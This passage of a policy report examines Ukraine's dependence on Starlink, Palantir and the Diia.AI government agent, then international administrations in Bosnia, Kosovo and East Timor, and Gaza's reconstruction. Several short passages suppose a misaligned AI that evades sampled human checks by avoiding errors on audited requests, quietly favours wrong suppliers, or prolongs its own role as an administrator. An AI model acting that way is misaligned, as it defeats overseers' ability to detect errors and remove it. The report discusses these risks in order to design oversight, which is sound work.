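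On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units lost service along the whole front. SpaceX blamed a failure in its own internal software, which neither Musk's denial nor his commercial interests could have prevented.

### Speed limits in 2026

Russian troops had been using Starlink too. SpaceX does not sell it in Russia, but the troops obtained terminals through other countries and registered them to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By January 2026 Russia was putting terminals on attack drones. Ukraine proposed several technical remedies, and from 1 February SpaceX automatically blocked terminals moving at drone speed, according to EMPR's *Fedorov Announces Starlink Terminal Verification in Ukraine and Fight Against Russian Drones* (2026). SpaceX imposed the limit of 72 km/h within a week of Ukraine's request.

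Ukraine then introduced a "whitelist" of permitted terminals, and SpaceX would disconnect every terminal not on it. According to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*, civilians could register at a public service centre, while soldiers registered through DELTA, the Ukrainian army's digital system.

Russian troops reported mass Starlink failures on 5 February. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, claimed that their units had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many places. According to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*, he added that Ukrainian units had trouble only where they had not registered in time. Both sides agreed that the block had an effect, though Beskrestnov had every reason to exaggerate it.

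The whitelist is the best evidence that Ukraine has influence over SpaceX, but it also made it easier to disconnect some users and not others. Anyone who had the full list and controlled the network could presumably cut off the army and leave the hospitals connected.

On the night of 14 October, Ukrainian crews began losing contact with drones carrying Starshield terminals. One soldier told reporters that his unit first blamed the weather, because an ordinary Starlink terminal was still working. By morning the unit's other Starshield terminals had failed too. It later emerged that any Starshield terminal moving faster than about 160 km/h lost its signal, and that nobody had warned Ukraine. Units lost drones worth millions of dollars and called off many operations, according to ot.gr.

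Service recovered after about a week, but on 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the limit was back and that the army had confirmed it was systematic. According to Telegraf's *Starshield снова ограничили*, the limit kept Ukrainian interceptors from catching Russia's new jet-powered drones, some of which had already hit their targets. Musk denied deliberately slowing Starshield and said the US government controlled it.

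The October interruption followed a quarrel between Zelensky and President Trump, who had just called for Zelensky's replacement. Trump said the United States was still sharing intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data*. The timing looks suspicious, but it does not show who set the limit or why.

This is the attribution problem that Kempkey and colleagues describe, although no AI was involved. A competent army with direct lines to Washington noticed the failure within hours, but a month later the Ukrainian president and the head of SpaceX still disagreed in public about whether it was deliberate.

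### Palantir's software and its terms

Palantir is a US company whose software combines data from sources such as satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages so that analysts can search it and use it for planning. The company has worked in Ukraine since June 2022. The software's main military uses there are analysing Russian air attacks, processing intelligence and planning long-range strikes, according to Focus' *От ПВО до deepstrikes*. For targeting, it gathers what is known about a possible target and the defences around it. Public descriptions do not make clear how far it goes in recommending strikes.

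According to UNITED24 Media, Palantir has also worked with Ukraine's economy ministry on demining since 2023, providing software that helps decide which land to clear first. A mistake by the software is less likely to go unnoticed than one in an intelligence report, because deminers still have to search the ground.

The newest part of the arrangement is the Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026. Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's programme for defence start-ups. Developers who pass a security check get free access to Palantir's tools and to recordings Ukraine made during attacks by Shaheds, the long-range drones Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. They use the recordings to train some 80 AI models, including one that distinguishes a Shahed from a Ukrainian drone or a bird, one that identifies the type of target, and one that decides whether to use a weapon. Some of the models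 are meant to run on interceptor drones and others in command posts.

By 11 June, more than 100 companies had access to Ukraine's battlefield data through Palantir software, but the public announcements do not include the commercial terms or details of who has which rights to the data, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026).

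Palantir itself has made the most reassuring statements. The company told Al Jazeera that customers own and control their data and that it never keeps or uses the data for its own purposes. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told a German interviewer that Ukrainians write and control almost all the code for air defence and targeting. He said that Palantir had no access and that "I can't stop them from doing it". The critical newsletter Events in Ukraine, which quotes the interview, notes that he was trying to win over German customers. It also suggests that the army uses Palantir mainly for higher-level planning and DELTA for tactical work.

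Iryna Terekh, a co-founder of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, claims in 24 Kanal's *Слили просто так* that all of Ukraine's military information systems connect to Palantir's cloud and that all data from the front automatically reaches the Americans, for nothing in return. She offered no proof, and her company might want to sell such tools itself.

Palantir may gain from the arrangement even if Karp is right. Elke Schwarz, a lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, argued that a firm can benefit from processing data it doesn't own or keep, according to IBTimes UK's *Palantir News*. For example, engineers who have helped build models for shooting down Shahed drones can apply what they learned to later models.

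Poland, by comparison, agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300 million over five years for Palantir's Maven system, and its defence minister said Poland would be the sole owner of the "keys, servers and information", according to UNN's *Poland has signed an agreement with Palantir on using AI for defense* (2026). Ukraine may have similar rights, but Poland had the time and money to negotiate as an ordinary customer, and its minister could tell voters what the country had bought.

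Fedorov, who had become defence minister in January 2026, announced the Dataroom. By September he had left office and was starting a military technology company with Karp's backing (Gonzalez, 2026, *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm*). If Ukraine wants to renegotiate the Dataroom agreement, one of the people who knows it best is now in business with the other side, though this is not evidence that the agreement was improper.

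### Diia.AI and the agentic state

Diia is the Ukrainian government's app and website for public services. Koval, a deputy digital minister, writes in *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services* that the app has over 24 million users. Given her job, the article is partly an advertisement, but few governments have anything on Diia's scale.

In autumn 2025 the ministry added Diia.AI to the website. The Ukrainian company Kitsoft built it on Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 model, according to the Atlantic Council. It can issue a certificate of income when a user asks for one in ordinary language. In May 2026 the ministry added a similar agent to the phone app. That agent can issue proof of residence for adults and children, take payment for traffic fines, and give advice, for instance on payments for people displaced by the war.

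The website and the app have separate user counts. By May some 350,000 people had tried the service on the website and sent about two million messages, according to Holovne v Ukraini's *В Україні запускають Дія.AI* (2026). The app's agent passed a million users about a week after its launch, and three million within a month. In November the digital minister, Ferchuk, wrote in *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни* (2026) that Diia.AI had helped 3.7 million people in her first 100 days in office. The ministry supplied all of these figures, and none of them measures how often the agent gave a wrong answer.

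The ministry's long-term aim is an "agentic state", in which AI agents do many administrative tasks and offer services before anyone asks. When a child is born, for example, Diia already lists benefits the parents can choose from. Oleksandr Bornyakov, who ran the ministry in the first half of 2026, said future agents should resolve requests autonomously and minimise the human factor, according to Highload's *Від «Дії» до Agentic State*.

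Ferchuk writes that no single database holds everything about everyone. This technical safeguard would limit what an agent or a hacker could reach through one connection. The ministry also refuses to send military call-up notices through Diia, because it thinks people would stop trusting the app.

Koval describes three other safeguards, all of them promises that concern private companies: a place where companies can test AI products under expert supervision, a group of firms that regulate themselves, and a policy of preparing businesses before passing laws. She does not say who checks Diia.AI's answers.

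### Fewer clerks and fewer checks

Officials and their supporters say that Ukraine needs the agents because it is short of people. Many of its most talented citizens are in the army or abroad, and some are dead. The shortage is real and will outlast the fighting. *Rebuilding Ukraine* (Goncharuk, 2026) puts the shortfall of skilled construction workers alone at up to 800,000. In an interview with Shevchenko (2026), *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*, Roman Kyslyi, the digital ministry's head of AI, argued that Ukraine is not in a position to be cautious in developing the technology. Andrew D'Anieri, who wrote the Atlantic Council article and admires Diia.AI, thinks the ministry might not have pushed it so fast without the war. His view lends some support to Kempkey and colleagues' argument about deployment pressure, though letting an agent issue residence certificates is very different from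 giving it military command.

The worry is that a ministry that replaces its clerks with software also loses the people who could tell when the software is wrong.

But checking takes far less work than doing the job by hand. If each of the 3.7 million people made one request, that was 37,000 a day. Checking 1% of them, at ten minutes each, would take a ministry about eight full-time staff, which even a country at war can find.

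A sample like that is good at catching common mistakes but not rare ones. An error in one request in 10,000 would affect 370 people over the 100 days, and the eight checkers would see about four of those cases. If the four looked unrelated, the checkers might not suspect a common cause. A misaligned system that knew which requests the staff would check could also avoid making errors in those requests.

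The checkers also have to know the work. Checking proof of residence is easy, because they only have to compare the address with the register. A claim about a destroyed house is much harder, because they have to judge photographs, old deeds and a neighbour's statement. Clerks learn to do this by handling claims. If AI agents handle nearly all claims for ten years, the ministry may be unable to find eight qualified checkers even if it has the money to hire them.

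Losing human checks does less harm, however, if those checks were corrupt. The defence ministry plans to use AI to analyse battlefield data and determine which drones to buy, partly because officials who choose suppliers can take bribes. But an AI that decides which drones an army buys can affect much more than one that issues certificates, and its mistakes would be harder to recognise.

### The cost of leaving

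Nobody has published a full plan for replacing any of the three systems. The times below are rough estimates from how each one works.

| | Starlink and Starshield | Palantir | Diia.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest substitute | OneWeb, HiSky, radio relays | DELTA and new Ukrainian tools | Diia's ordinary forms, or another language model |
| What Ukraine would have to change | Terminals, software, crew training | Data connections, planning tools, perhaps the trained models | The link to the model, followed by new tests |
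| Time | Years for the whole army | Unknown while the terms are secret | Weeks or months |

Diia.AI is the easiest to give up because the older service still exists. If Google withdrew, people would go back to filling in forms on their phones. This will change if the ministry removes the forms or gives agents work that it can no longer do any other way.

How hard it would be for Ukraine to leave Palantir depends largely on whether the data and models work without Palantir's software. If Ukraine saved its recordings in a common format and kept its own copies, leaving would mostly mean writing new tools and training analysts to use them. A model already loaded onto an interceptor would presumably keep working, but it would get worse as Russia changed its drones unless Ukraine could retrain it somewhere else.

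Starlink is by far the hardest to replace. Its nearest European rival, OneWeb, has about 600 satellites to Starlink's 10,000. OneWeb's terminals cost about 45 times as much as Starlink's and are too bulky for many drones, according to Elbadil's *مخاوف أوروبية من الاعتماد على Starlink تدفع إلى بدائل بطيئة في البناء*, which cites *The Economist*. They also use different technology, so Ukraine could not connect its existing terminals to the new network. It would have to replace thousands of them, adapt its software and retrain the crews without interrupting operations, according to Báo Mới's *Hệ thống liên lạc vệ tinh của châu Âu*.

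Money would not solve the shortage of satellite capacity. In March 2025 OneWeb had one satellite over Ukraine at a time, with a capacity of 7.2 gigabits a second. If each drone video feed needs 5 megabits a second, about 1,400 feeds would use all of that capacity. Thousands of OneWeb terminals already operate in Ukraine, and customers have booked all the capacity available there, according to Defence24's *Ukraine wants a European Starlink*.

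Europe is adding satellites, but slowly. The EU plans to launch 348 for IRIS² from 2029, and Germany wants 50 military satellites working by the same year. The Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia hope to launch up to 50 a year from 2028. In March 2026 EU governments authorised talks on letting Ukraine join GOVSATCOM, a service that pools satellites Europe already has. A senior Ukrainian official expects progress on a European alternative within five years, but Ukraine's Starshield contract runs out long before those five years are up.

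### Ukraine's bargaining and its own systems

Ukraine has carried out some operations without relying on SpaceX. Starlink does not work on the Russian side of the front, so Ukraine's army reportedly used OneWeb during the seven months it held part of Russia's Kursk region. An officer told *The Times* that a strike on the Crimean bridge relied on Ukraine's own communications and on drones that relayed the video signal.

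Reports since late October 2026 say that some long-range drones carry an alternative to Starlink from HiSky, an Israeli company whose network covers all of European Russia. The network cannot carry good live video, but it lets an operator change a drone's route or target in flight. Serhiy Sternenko, who raises money for drones, said that on one day every drone with Starlink failed to reach a Russian drone base, while those with an alternative system hit it.

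These substitutes work better for a single raid than for an army's daily operations. Terekh said that Fire Point's workaround for the Starshield limits cost more and, by the company's estimate, provided only 15% to 20% of the full system's capability.

Ukraine is also trying to build its own satellite network. On 1 October 2026, a SpaceX rocket carried a small test satellite into orbit for the Ukrainian company HIMERA and a Danish partner. Continuous coverage of Ukraine would take at least 100 such satellites.

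Ukraine is more independent in software and drones. It developed DELTA, and Brave1 gave 116 grants worth more than 963 million hryvnias in Ferchuk's first 100 days. The digital ministry wants complete independence in AI by 2030. It is working with about 50 institutions on a Ukrainian language model, according to 24 Kanal's *Как Минцифра использует искусственный интеллект в государстве*. Ukraine has also moved its main data centres underground and keeps backup copies of its records abroad. However, Goncharuk notes that most of the drones Ukraine imports come from China, which has close ties to Russia.

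Cooley and Spruyt's argument about incomplete contracts fits Ukraine's reliance on SpaceX poorly. It suggests that Ukraine's position should improve with time, as Algeria's did when it took over French oil operations, but those oil wells were in Algeria. SpaceX's satellites are in orbit and its engineers are in California, so Ukraine would not gain control of the service even if it seized every terminal in the country. Ukraine's position with Palantir is more likely to improve, provided that Ukraine really does hold the data and the keys.

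Ukraine may do better by making itself a valuable customer. Kyivstar, its largest mobile operator, is working with Starlink to connect ordinary phones by satellite. Dario Garcia de Viedma, of Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, told Euronews that SpaceX would find it harder to justify a shutdown if it was earning money from civilians as well as military contracts. The deal would also make more Ukrainians depend on SpaceX. Garcia de Viedma thought Ukraine was knowingly giving up some sovereignty to win the war. That seems right, and most governments in its position would probably do the same.

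### A company and a misaligned AI

A Ukrainian minister can telephone SpaceX's owner, and the company wants to be paid and has to answer to courts and legislators. On 13 November 2026 two US senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, demanded the preservation of all documents and messages about Ukraine's access to Starlink and Starshield. If the senators get to read these records, the public may learn who set the speed limit.

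Ukraine would have none of these ways to influence a misaligned AI. It could offer the AI money, but could not know what the AI wanted the money for, and a court cannot punish software. Ukraine could still influence the company that runs the AI, as long as the AI stays on that company's servers.

Depending on Google might make Diia.AI safer in one respect, because Google might notice a problem before the ministry did and could then switch the model off. Running its own model would free Ukraine from foreign pressure, but only Ukrainian officials, who are already short of staff, could monitor the model and stop it. Ukraine could keep some of both benefits by running its own model and paying outside experts to inspect it.

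The Starlink failures, like the ransomware attack in Costa Rica, were noticed because they caused disruption. An AI that chose drones for the army could favour the wrong supplier without cutting off anyone's service. Pilots might complain about the drones, but commanders could blame Russian jamming or a bad batch of parts. To find the real cause, someone would have to compare the system's choices with results at the front, and they would need the authority to overrule the system to fix the problem.

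## International administration of Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor

After the violence of the 1990s, outsiders took charge of government in Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor, whereas Ukraine's government chose its foreign suppliers and kept running the country itself. Kosovo and East Timor came under transitional administrations, which are international bodies that temporarily govern a territory after a war. Bosnia kept its elected parliaments, but a foreign diplomat gained the power to overrule them.

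The outside administrators in all three places said they meant to leave. The UN gave up power in East Timor in under three years, then had to send police back four years later. Bosnia still has a High Representative after 31 years, and Kosovo still has a UN mission after 27.

### Bosnia's High Representative

The Bosnian war killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995. The Dayton agreement ended the war and divided the country into two largely self-governing parts, the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. It also created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. At first he could only help the parties settle their disputes, and he had no command over soldiers or police (Knaus and Martin, *Travails of the European Raj*, 2003).

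Two years later Bosnia's leaders had not agreed on a flag, a passport or a currency. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of 55 states and agencies that supports the peace process, met in Bonn and "welcomed" the High Representative's intention to make binding decisions when the parties could not agree, and to act against officials who broke the agreement. This authority became known as the Bonn powers. He imposed a citizenship law the same month, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, and a flag in February 1998.

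Lawyers still argue about whether he was entitled to do this. The Dayton agreement makes the High Representative the final authority on what its civilian provisions mean, which let him interpret the limits on his own power. The council took this authority to cover making laws and dismissing officials, but New Eastern Europe (2025) points out that the agreement never mentions the council. Banning (2014), in *The ‘Bonn Powers’ of the High Representative in Bosnia Herzegovina*, calls the powers a "legal figment". In a 2010 review of the decisions for the EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, Bart Szewczyk pointed out that the UN Security Council had endorsed the council's reading in 1998.

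The High Representative used the powers 31 times in 1998 and 153 times in 2002. By the end of 2002 he had dismissed more than 100 people, who had no independent body to appeal to. One was Mile Marčeta, the elected Serb mayor of Drvar, who had campaigned for refugees to return. Croat extremists had beaten him, and the High Representative removed him in 1999 on the grounds that the attack and continuing threats kept him from doing his job. On one day in 2004, Paddy Ashdown, the British politician who then held the post, dismissed 60 elected politicians, according to the Belfer Center. Some bans lasted years, including one imposed in November 1999 that the High Representative's office, the OHR, lifted in August 2014.

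The treatment of judges shows how the powers grew. In 2000 the OHR set up a system in which citizens could complain about corrupt or biased judges and investigators looked for proof. In the Federation, 572 complaints in 2002 led to 70 investigations, and only six judges and prosecutors in the whole country lost their jobs. The OHR then made all judges and prosecutors resign, reapply and prove their own fitness. The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, objected that this removed judges with life tenure without establishing any misconduct. The courts may have been full of bad judges, but the new procedure could not show that either.

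Szewczyk counted nearly 900 decisions by the High Representative up to January 2010, and the Forum of Federations (2025) put the total at almost 1,000 by November 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the rate fell from around 70 a year before 2010 to about six a year afterwards, although the office stayed open.

### Conditions for closing the OHR

In June 2006 the Peace Implementation Council announced that it would close the OHR within a year, but eight months later it changed its mind because it thought the country too unstable. In 2008 it set five objectives and two conditions for closing the office, known as "5+2". The objectives required Bosnia to divide state property between its levels of government, settle who owned military property, complete the arrangements for the disputed district of Brčko, stabilize public finances, and entrench the rule of law. The conditions were that Bosnia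 sign an association agreement with the EU, which it did within months, and that the council's steering board be satisfied that Bosnia was complying with Dayton.

No law can meet that last condition, because it depends on the judgment of the governments supervising the office. State property is a more concrete problem, but the OHR contributed to it. In 2005 Ashdown banned the sale of such property until parliament passed a law on it, and parliament never has. The dispute is now blocking investment projects around the country, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Brzo formiranje vlasti i rješavanje pitanja državne imovine ključni za napredak BiH* (2026).

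The EU tried to add pressure in 2009, when its members on the steering board said they could not consider a Bosnian application for membership while the OHR existed. Bosnia applied in 2016 and became a candidate in 2022, with the OHR still open.

The High Representative also depends on other people to enforce decisions. In February 2025 a Bosnian court convicted Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, of failing to carry out the High Representative's decisions. It sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years. The Office of the High Representative's *Sixty-seventh report of the High Representative* (2025) called the tensions of that period "an extraordinary crisis". Dodik lost his post that summer, after an appeals court upheld the verdict.

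Christian Schmidt of Germany, High Representative since 2021, announced his resignation in May 2026. He had hoped to leave once Bosnia completed the 5+2 programme, but said the reforms were unfinished and the Office of the High Representative (OHR) was therefore still essential, according to Karadza's *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH* (2026). The OHR described his resignation as a personal decision, while the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa attributed it to American pressure.

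His American deputy, Louis Crishock, took over on an acting basis on 1 July. The council wanted to choose a permanent successor within two weeks, but the United States backed an Italian candidate while European governments backed a French one (European Western Balkans, *Louis J. Crishock appointed as the Acting High Representative for BiH*, 2026). Crishock was still acting High Representative on 2 December. His October report found no progress on the 5+2 programme.

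Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, wants a final High Representative appointed with one task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). Russia and China want local leaders to take over at once. The general election in October somewhat strengthens the case for those leaders. For the first time, officials identified voters electronically and scanned ballots nationwide, and hand counts differed only slightly from the machines' results, according to Slobodna Bosna's *OGLASIO SE OHR* (2026).

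### The UN mission in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its campaign against Kosovo's Albanian majority. Yugoslav forces withdrew in June, and Security Council Resolution 1244 put a UN mission, UNMIK, in charge of the territory. UNMIK's head held all legislative and executive power and controlled the courts. One of his early regulations let people use the German mark.

UNMIK handed over this power in stages. Kosovo elected an assembly in 2001, but the UN kept final authority and would not discuss independence until Kosovo met a list of standards. In March 2004 riots killed 19 people, and foreign governments became more worried about delay than about the standards. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008. An EU mission took over much of the UN's police and justice work, and another international office supervised the new state until 2012.

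UNMIK no longer governs Kosovo. It reports to the Security Council on matters such as the demolition of Serb-owned buildings and alleged mistreatment by the police, according to Albeu's *Security Council discusses Kosovo in New York today* (2026). In 2025 the Serbian newspaper Dnevnik reported that the United States had called UNMIK a bloated peacekeeping mission without peacekeepers that spends 81% of its budget on staff. Britain says a review of the mission is overdue, according to the FCDO's *We continue to call on Kosovo and Serbia to resolve outstanding disagreements*.

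UNMIK survives because of how the Security Council worded Resolution 1244. The council set up the mission for 12 months, to continue after that unless the council decided otherwise. Closing it therefore takes a new resolution, which Russia or China can veto. China wants the mission to continue, according to Telegrafi's *SHBA kërkon mbylljen e UNMIK-ut në Kosovë*. Serbia, which does not recognise Kosovo's independence, calls UNMIK essential (Yeni Şafak's *UN envoy warns of Kosovo tensions but welcomes end to deadlock*). Serbia also values the resolution because it reaffirms Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. Kosovo's own foreign minister asked the council to turn the mission into a route to UN membership, in a speech printed in Telegrafi's *Fjalimi i plotë i Konjufcës në KS të OKB-së*.

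UNMIK still exists, although Kosovo could manage well without it. An arrangement can become entrenched even when a society does not depend on it, if removing it requires the consent of someone who gains from keeping it.

### East Timor's early exit

Indonesia had occupied East Timor, now called Timor-Leste, since 1975. In August 1999, 78.5% of voters chose independence. Militias backed by Indonesia's army then killed more than 1,000 people and wrecked most of the territory's buildings, and the Indonesians who had run its offices left. An Australian-led force restored order. In October the Security Council gave a new UN mission, UNTAET, the same sweeping powers as UNMIK.

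Timorese leaders soon complained that the foreigners hardly consulted them. In July 2000 the head of the mission, the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello, formed a cabinet of four Timorese and four foreigners. Voters elected an assembly in 2001 to write a constitution, and the country became independent on 20 May 2002. Smaller UN missions stayed to advise and help with security, and the last peacekeeping troops left in 2005.

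In early 2006 almost 600 soldiers, more than a third of the army, left their barracks and complained of discrimination against people from the west of the country. The government dismissed them. By late May soldiers and police were shooting at each other in the capital, Dili. The violence killed at least 37 people and drove about 150,000 of the country's roughly one million people from their homes. At the government's request, Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and Portugal sent forces. In August the UN set up another mission, which took over much of the policing and stayed until the end of 2012.

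Many people concluded that the UN had left too early, which is probably partly right, but some of the trouble began under UN administration. UNTAET recruited some of the new police from former members of Indonesia's police, while guerrillas who had fought Indonesia formed the core of the army. Two more years of the same policy might not have reconciled the two forces.

The mistake was also reversible, because the government could invite peacekeepers back and Australia was nearby and willing to send them. Timor-Leste has managed without them since 2012 and joined the regional bloc ASEAN in 2025, although the World Bank still listed it as institutionally fragile for fiscal year 2026.

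### The exit problem

An administrator who leaves early risks a collapse like the one in Dili. If he stays, local politicians can let him make the hard decisions, and their failure to decide then looks like proof that the country still needs him.

Knaus and Martin report that the Office of the High Representative (OHR) imposed ten laws in Bosnia the day after the election of November 2000, even though parties that foreign governments liked were about to take office. Some of those parties then said they would form a government only if the OHR took charge of the most controversial economic and social policies. Knaus and Martin also describe how the OHR kept changing the justification for its powers, first citing the need for order, then the strength of nationalist parties, and then crime and corruption.

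If frequent decrees made Bosnian politicians irresponsible, they should have become more responsible when the High Representative later issued fewer, but the 5+2 programme suggests that they did not. Knaus and Martin could answer that politicians still expected a rescue in an emergency. Szewczyk argued instead that there would be deadlock with or without a High Representative, because the constitution lets each of the three main ethnic groups block laws. He called the OHR's decisions a "release valve" for that deadlock. Both explanations may be true, since a politician with a veto has even less reason to compromise if a foreigner will step in.

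Szewczyk thought the Bonn powers were legitimate on the whole. He wanted the OHR to keep them for protecting peace, democracy and human rights, and to hold a formal hearing before each decision. In *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj*, Perry (2003) argued that the lack of protest suggested most Bosnians tacitly agreed with the High Representative's decrees and dismissals. But people may also keep quiet because they see no way to object. Transitions Online's *Dubious Democracy by Fiat* complained that Bosnians were missing from the debate.

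Ashdown drew nearly the opposite lesson to Knaus and Martin. In *What I Learned in Bosnia*, he regretted that foreigners had measured democracy by the number of elections they could organise, which had slowed the fight against crime and corruption.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thought much of the talk about "local ownership" was dishonest. In *You, the People*, he pointed out that a place local people could already run would not need a transitional administration. He preferred foreigners to admit they were in charge and say clearly how and when they would hand over power. Richard Caplan, in *International Governance of War-Torn Territories*, was more positive about what such administrations can achieve but criticised their weak accountability. In later work on exit strategies, he treated leaving as a gradual transition rather than a single date. That makes sense for a police force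 that needs training, but Bosnia shows the risk of letting outsiders also decide whether the transition is complete.

James Fearon and David Laitin argued in *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (2004) that modern administrators, unlike colonial rulers, want to leave quickly but can't. Fighting may resume unless somebody builds a police force and a tax office, and local leaders have little reason to raise taxes while foreigners pay. Fearon and Laitin suggested making the host country pay a growing share of the cost from its own revenue. They also doubted that every weak state should return to full independence, and thought some might remain under international monitoring.

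In *Why International Trusteeship Fails* (2014), David Lake and Christopher Fariss doubted that better design would be enough. They argued that a state willing to take on governing another country usually wants something from it, so it supports local leaders who will provide that. Those leaders have less support among their own people. A state that wanted nothing would be a fairer trustee, but it would have little reason to take on the work.

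The evidence on keeping the peace is better than the evidence on building institutions. Virginia Page Fortna compared civil wars that ended with and without peacekeepers and estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. None of the three territories has gone back to full-scale war. But her comparison covers peacekeeping in general, and most peacekeepers do not write laws or dismiss mayors, so her estimate does not isolate the effect of international administration.

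International administrators seem to find it easier to leave when a territory's political status is settled. The UN ran Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia that Serb forces had held, for two years and handed it back on schedule in January 1998, because the parties had agreed on that outcome in advance. East Timor had settled its status by referendum. In Bosnia and Kosovo, people still disagreed about which state should exist, and administrators could not resolve that by staying longer. These are only a few cases, though, and they differ in many other ways.

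### What limited the administrators

UNTAET's mandate had an end date, so the Security Council had to vote to extend it, while UNMIK's continues unless the council votes to end it. Knaus and Martin call the High Representative's mandate in Bosnia open-ended. It does not need the yearly vote that the EU's small peacekeeping force there does. Like UNTAET's mandate, the Board of Peace for Gaza has an end date, at the close of 2027.

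Money and staffing also limited what international administrators could do. The body that reviewed Bosnia's judges employed 64 people and cost more than $200,000 a month in 2002, which some government had to justify to its taxpayers. Bosnia has also had eight High Representatives, not counting Crishock, and each new one could drop a predecessor's plans or lift his bans. The OHR lost experience through this turnover, but it also kept any one person from building a career on ruling Bosnia.

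Foreign governments had other uses for their diplomats and soldiers and usually wanted to leave. Local protest gave them another reason to go. Protests won Timorese leaders seats in the cabinet, and the riots in Kosovo hastened talks on independence. Albin Kurti, who led protests against UNMIK in the 2000s, some of which turned violent, is now Kosovo's prime minister.

### An AI administrator

No AI system has governed a territory, so we can only reason about how these limits would apply to one. Suppose that after a war a government installs an AI to run its payroll, land registry and benefits, and that the system is cheap, runs without breaks and does the work better than the officials who might replace it.

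Budget pressure would nearly disappear. If the AI needed only 1% of the budget of the 64 people who reviewed Bosnia's judges, it would do their work for about $24,000 a year. Few finance ministers would try to cut so small an expense. Turnover would also matter less. A company might replace the model every year, but if each version came from the same company and did the same job, the government would depend on it just as much.

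Foreign governments might no longer hurry to leave, because they would have no soldiers at risk and few staff to bring home. The company running the AI would probably want to stay to keep earning fees. But low costs might ease the problem that Lake and Fariss describe. A country with no particular ambitions in the territory could afford to pay for the AI, so the territory would not have to accept a trustee that wanted something in return, though it would still have to trust the company.

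Protest could work if it were aimed at someone able to switch the AI off. But people may be slow to protest against a system that pays their pensions on time. Knaus and Martin believed that international missions, like other institutions, tend to prolong their own existence. An AI that did what its developers intended would not necessarily share that tendency, but a misaligned one might, and it would have strong reason to avoid giving people cause for complaint.

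A mandate that expires unless parliament renews it is the limit most likely to hold, because it does not depend on anyone getting tired or running out of money. But it only works if the government can do without the AI once the mandate expires. If nobody would get paid without the AI, parliament will renew the mandate every time. The government would have to keep people doing some of the work throughout, and accept that those cases would go more slowly.

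Administrators usually promise to leave when local officials can do the job, and this condition would have to change too if an AI were the administrator. Bosnian officials had advantages over foreign diplomats, such as knowing the language and staying for more than a few years. Local officials might have no such advantages over an AI, and they may never meet a condition that requires them to do the work as well as it does. A safer condition would require them only to meet a standard that the government sets before it installs the system.

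Someone else would also have to judge whether they had met it. Knaus and Martin noted that the OHR chaired the council that supervised it and normally drafted the council's report. They preferred the model of the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed for six months at most to handle a particular emergency. If he refused to step down, he became an outlaw whom anyone could remove, and the threat worked because Romans knew how to remove him. A government could write the same time limit into its contract for an AI, but to enforce it, the government would still need its own copy of the records, people who could take over the AI's work, and control of the servers.

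## Digital plans for the reconstruction of Gaza

The international body in charge of Gaza's reconstruction announced a digital platform for payments, health care and trade before it had entered the territory. In Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor, the difficulty was getting foreign officials to leave at the right time, and a later government in Gaza might also have to remove the software that such officials had installed.

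### Who governs Gaza

A ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, the Islamist group that has governed Gaza since 2007, took effect on 10 October 2025 under a 20-point plan from President Trump. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan that November in Resolution 2803. On paper, four bodies or officials share the work:

- The Board of Peace, which Trump leads, oversees the plan. Its UN mandate runs to the end of 2027.
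- Nickolay Mladenov, a former Bulgarian foreign minister, is the Board's High Representative for Gaza.
- The National Committee for the Administration of Gaza, a group of Palestinian technocrats, is supposed to run daily affairs.
- The International Stabilization Force, under the US general Jasper Jeffers, is supposed to keep order and disarm Hamas.

Hassan (2026), a lawyer who once advised Palestinian negotiators, points out in *The Board of Peace Plan for Gaza* that the Board's charter does not mention Gaza. She writes that the charter gives Trump almost complete authority over the Board's agenda, budget and subsidiary bodies, and she calls the Board his personal enterprise. The US Congress cannot oversee the Board's finances unless it appropriates money for the Board.

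The Board has had little chance to use these powers. In July 2026, Israel's cabinet approved the Board's entry into areas outside Hamas's control, starting in Rafah in the south (Eichner, 2026, *Cabinet approves Board of Peace entry into Gaza, starting in Rafah*). Two months later, neither the committee nor the force had gone in. Israel's army held about 60% of Gaza, Hamas had kept its weapons, and most people lived in tents or ruins (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump's Board of Peace proposes $3.1b blueprint to begin Gaza reconstruction*).

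Mladenov mainly blames Hamas for refusing to disarm. But World Israel News' *Board of Peace to push for massive Gaza reconstruction* (2026) reports that Hamas had agreed in principle to give up its weapons in stages as Israel withdrew, and that Israel wanted stronger guarantees. The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework* reports that in November a Board official said Israelis who wondered why disarmament had not begun should ask their own government.

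### The six-month recovery plan

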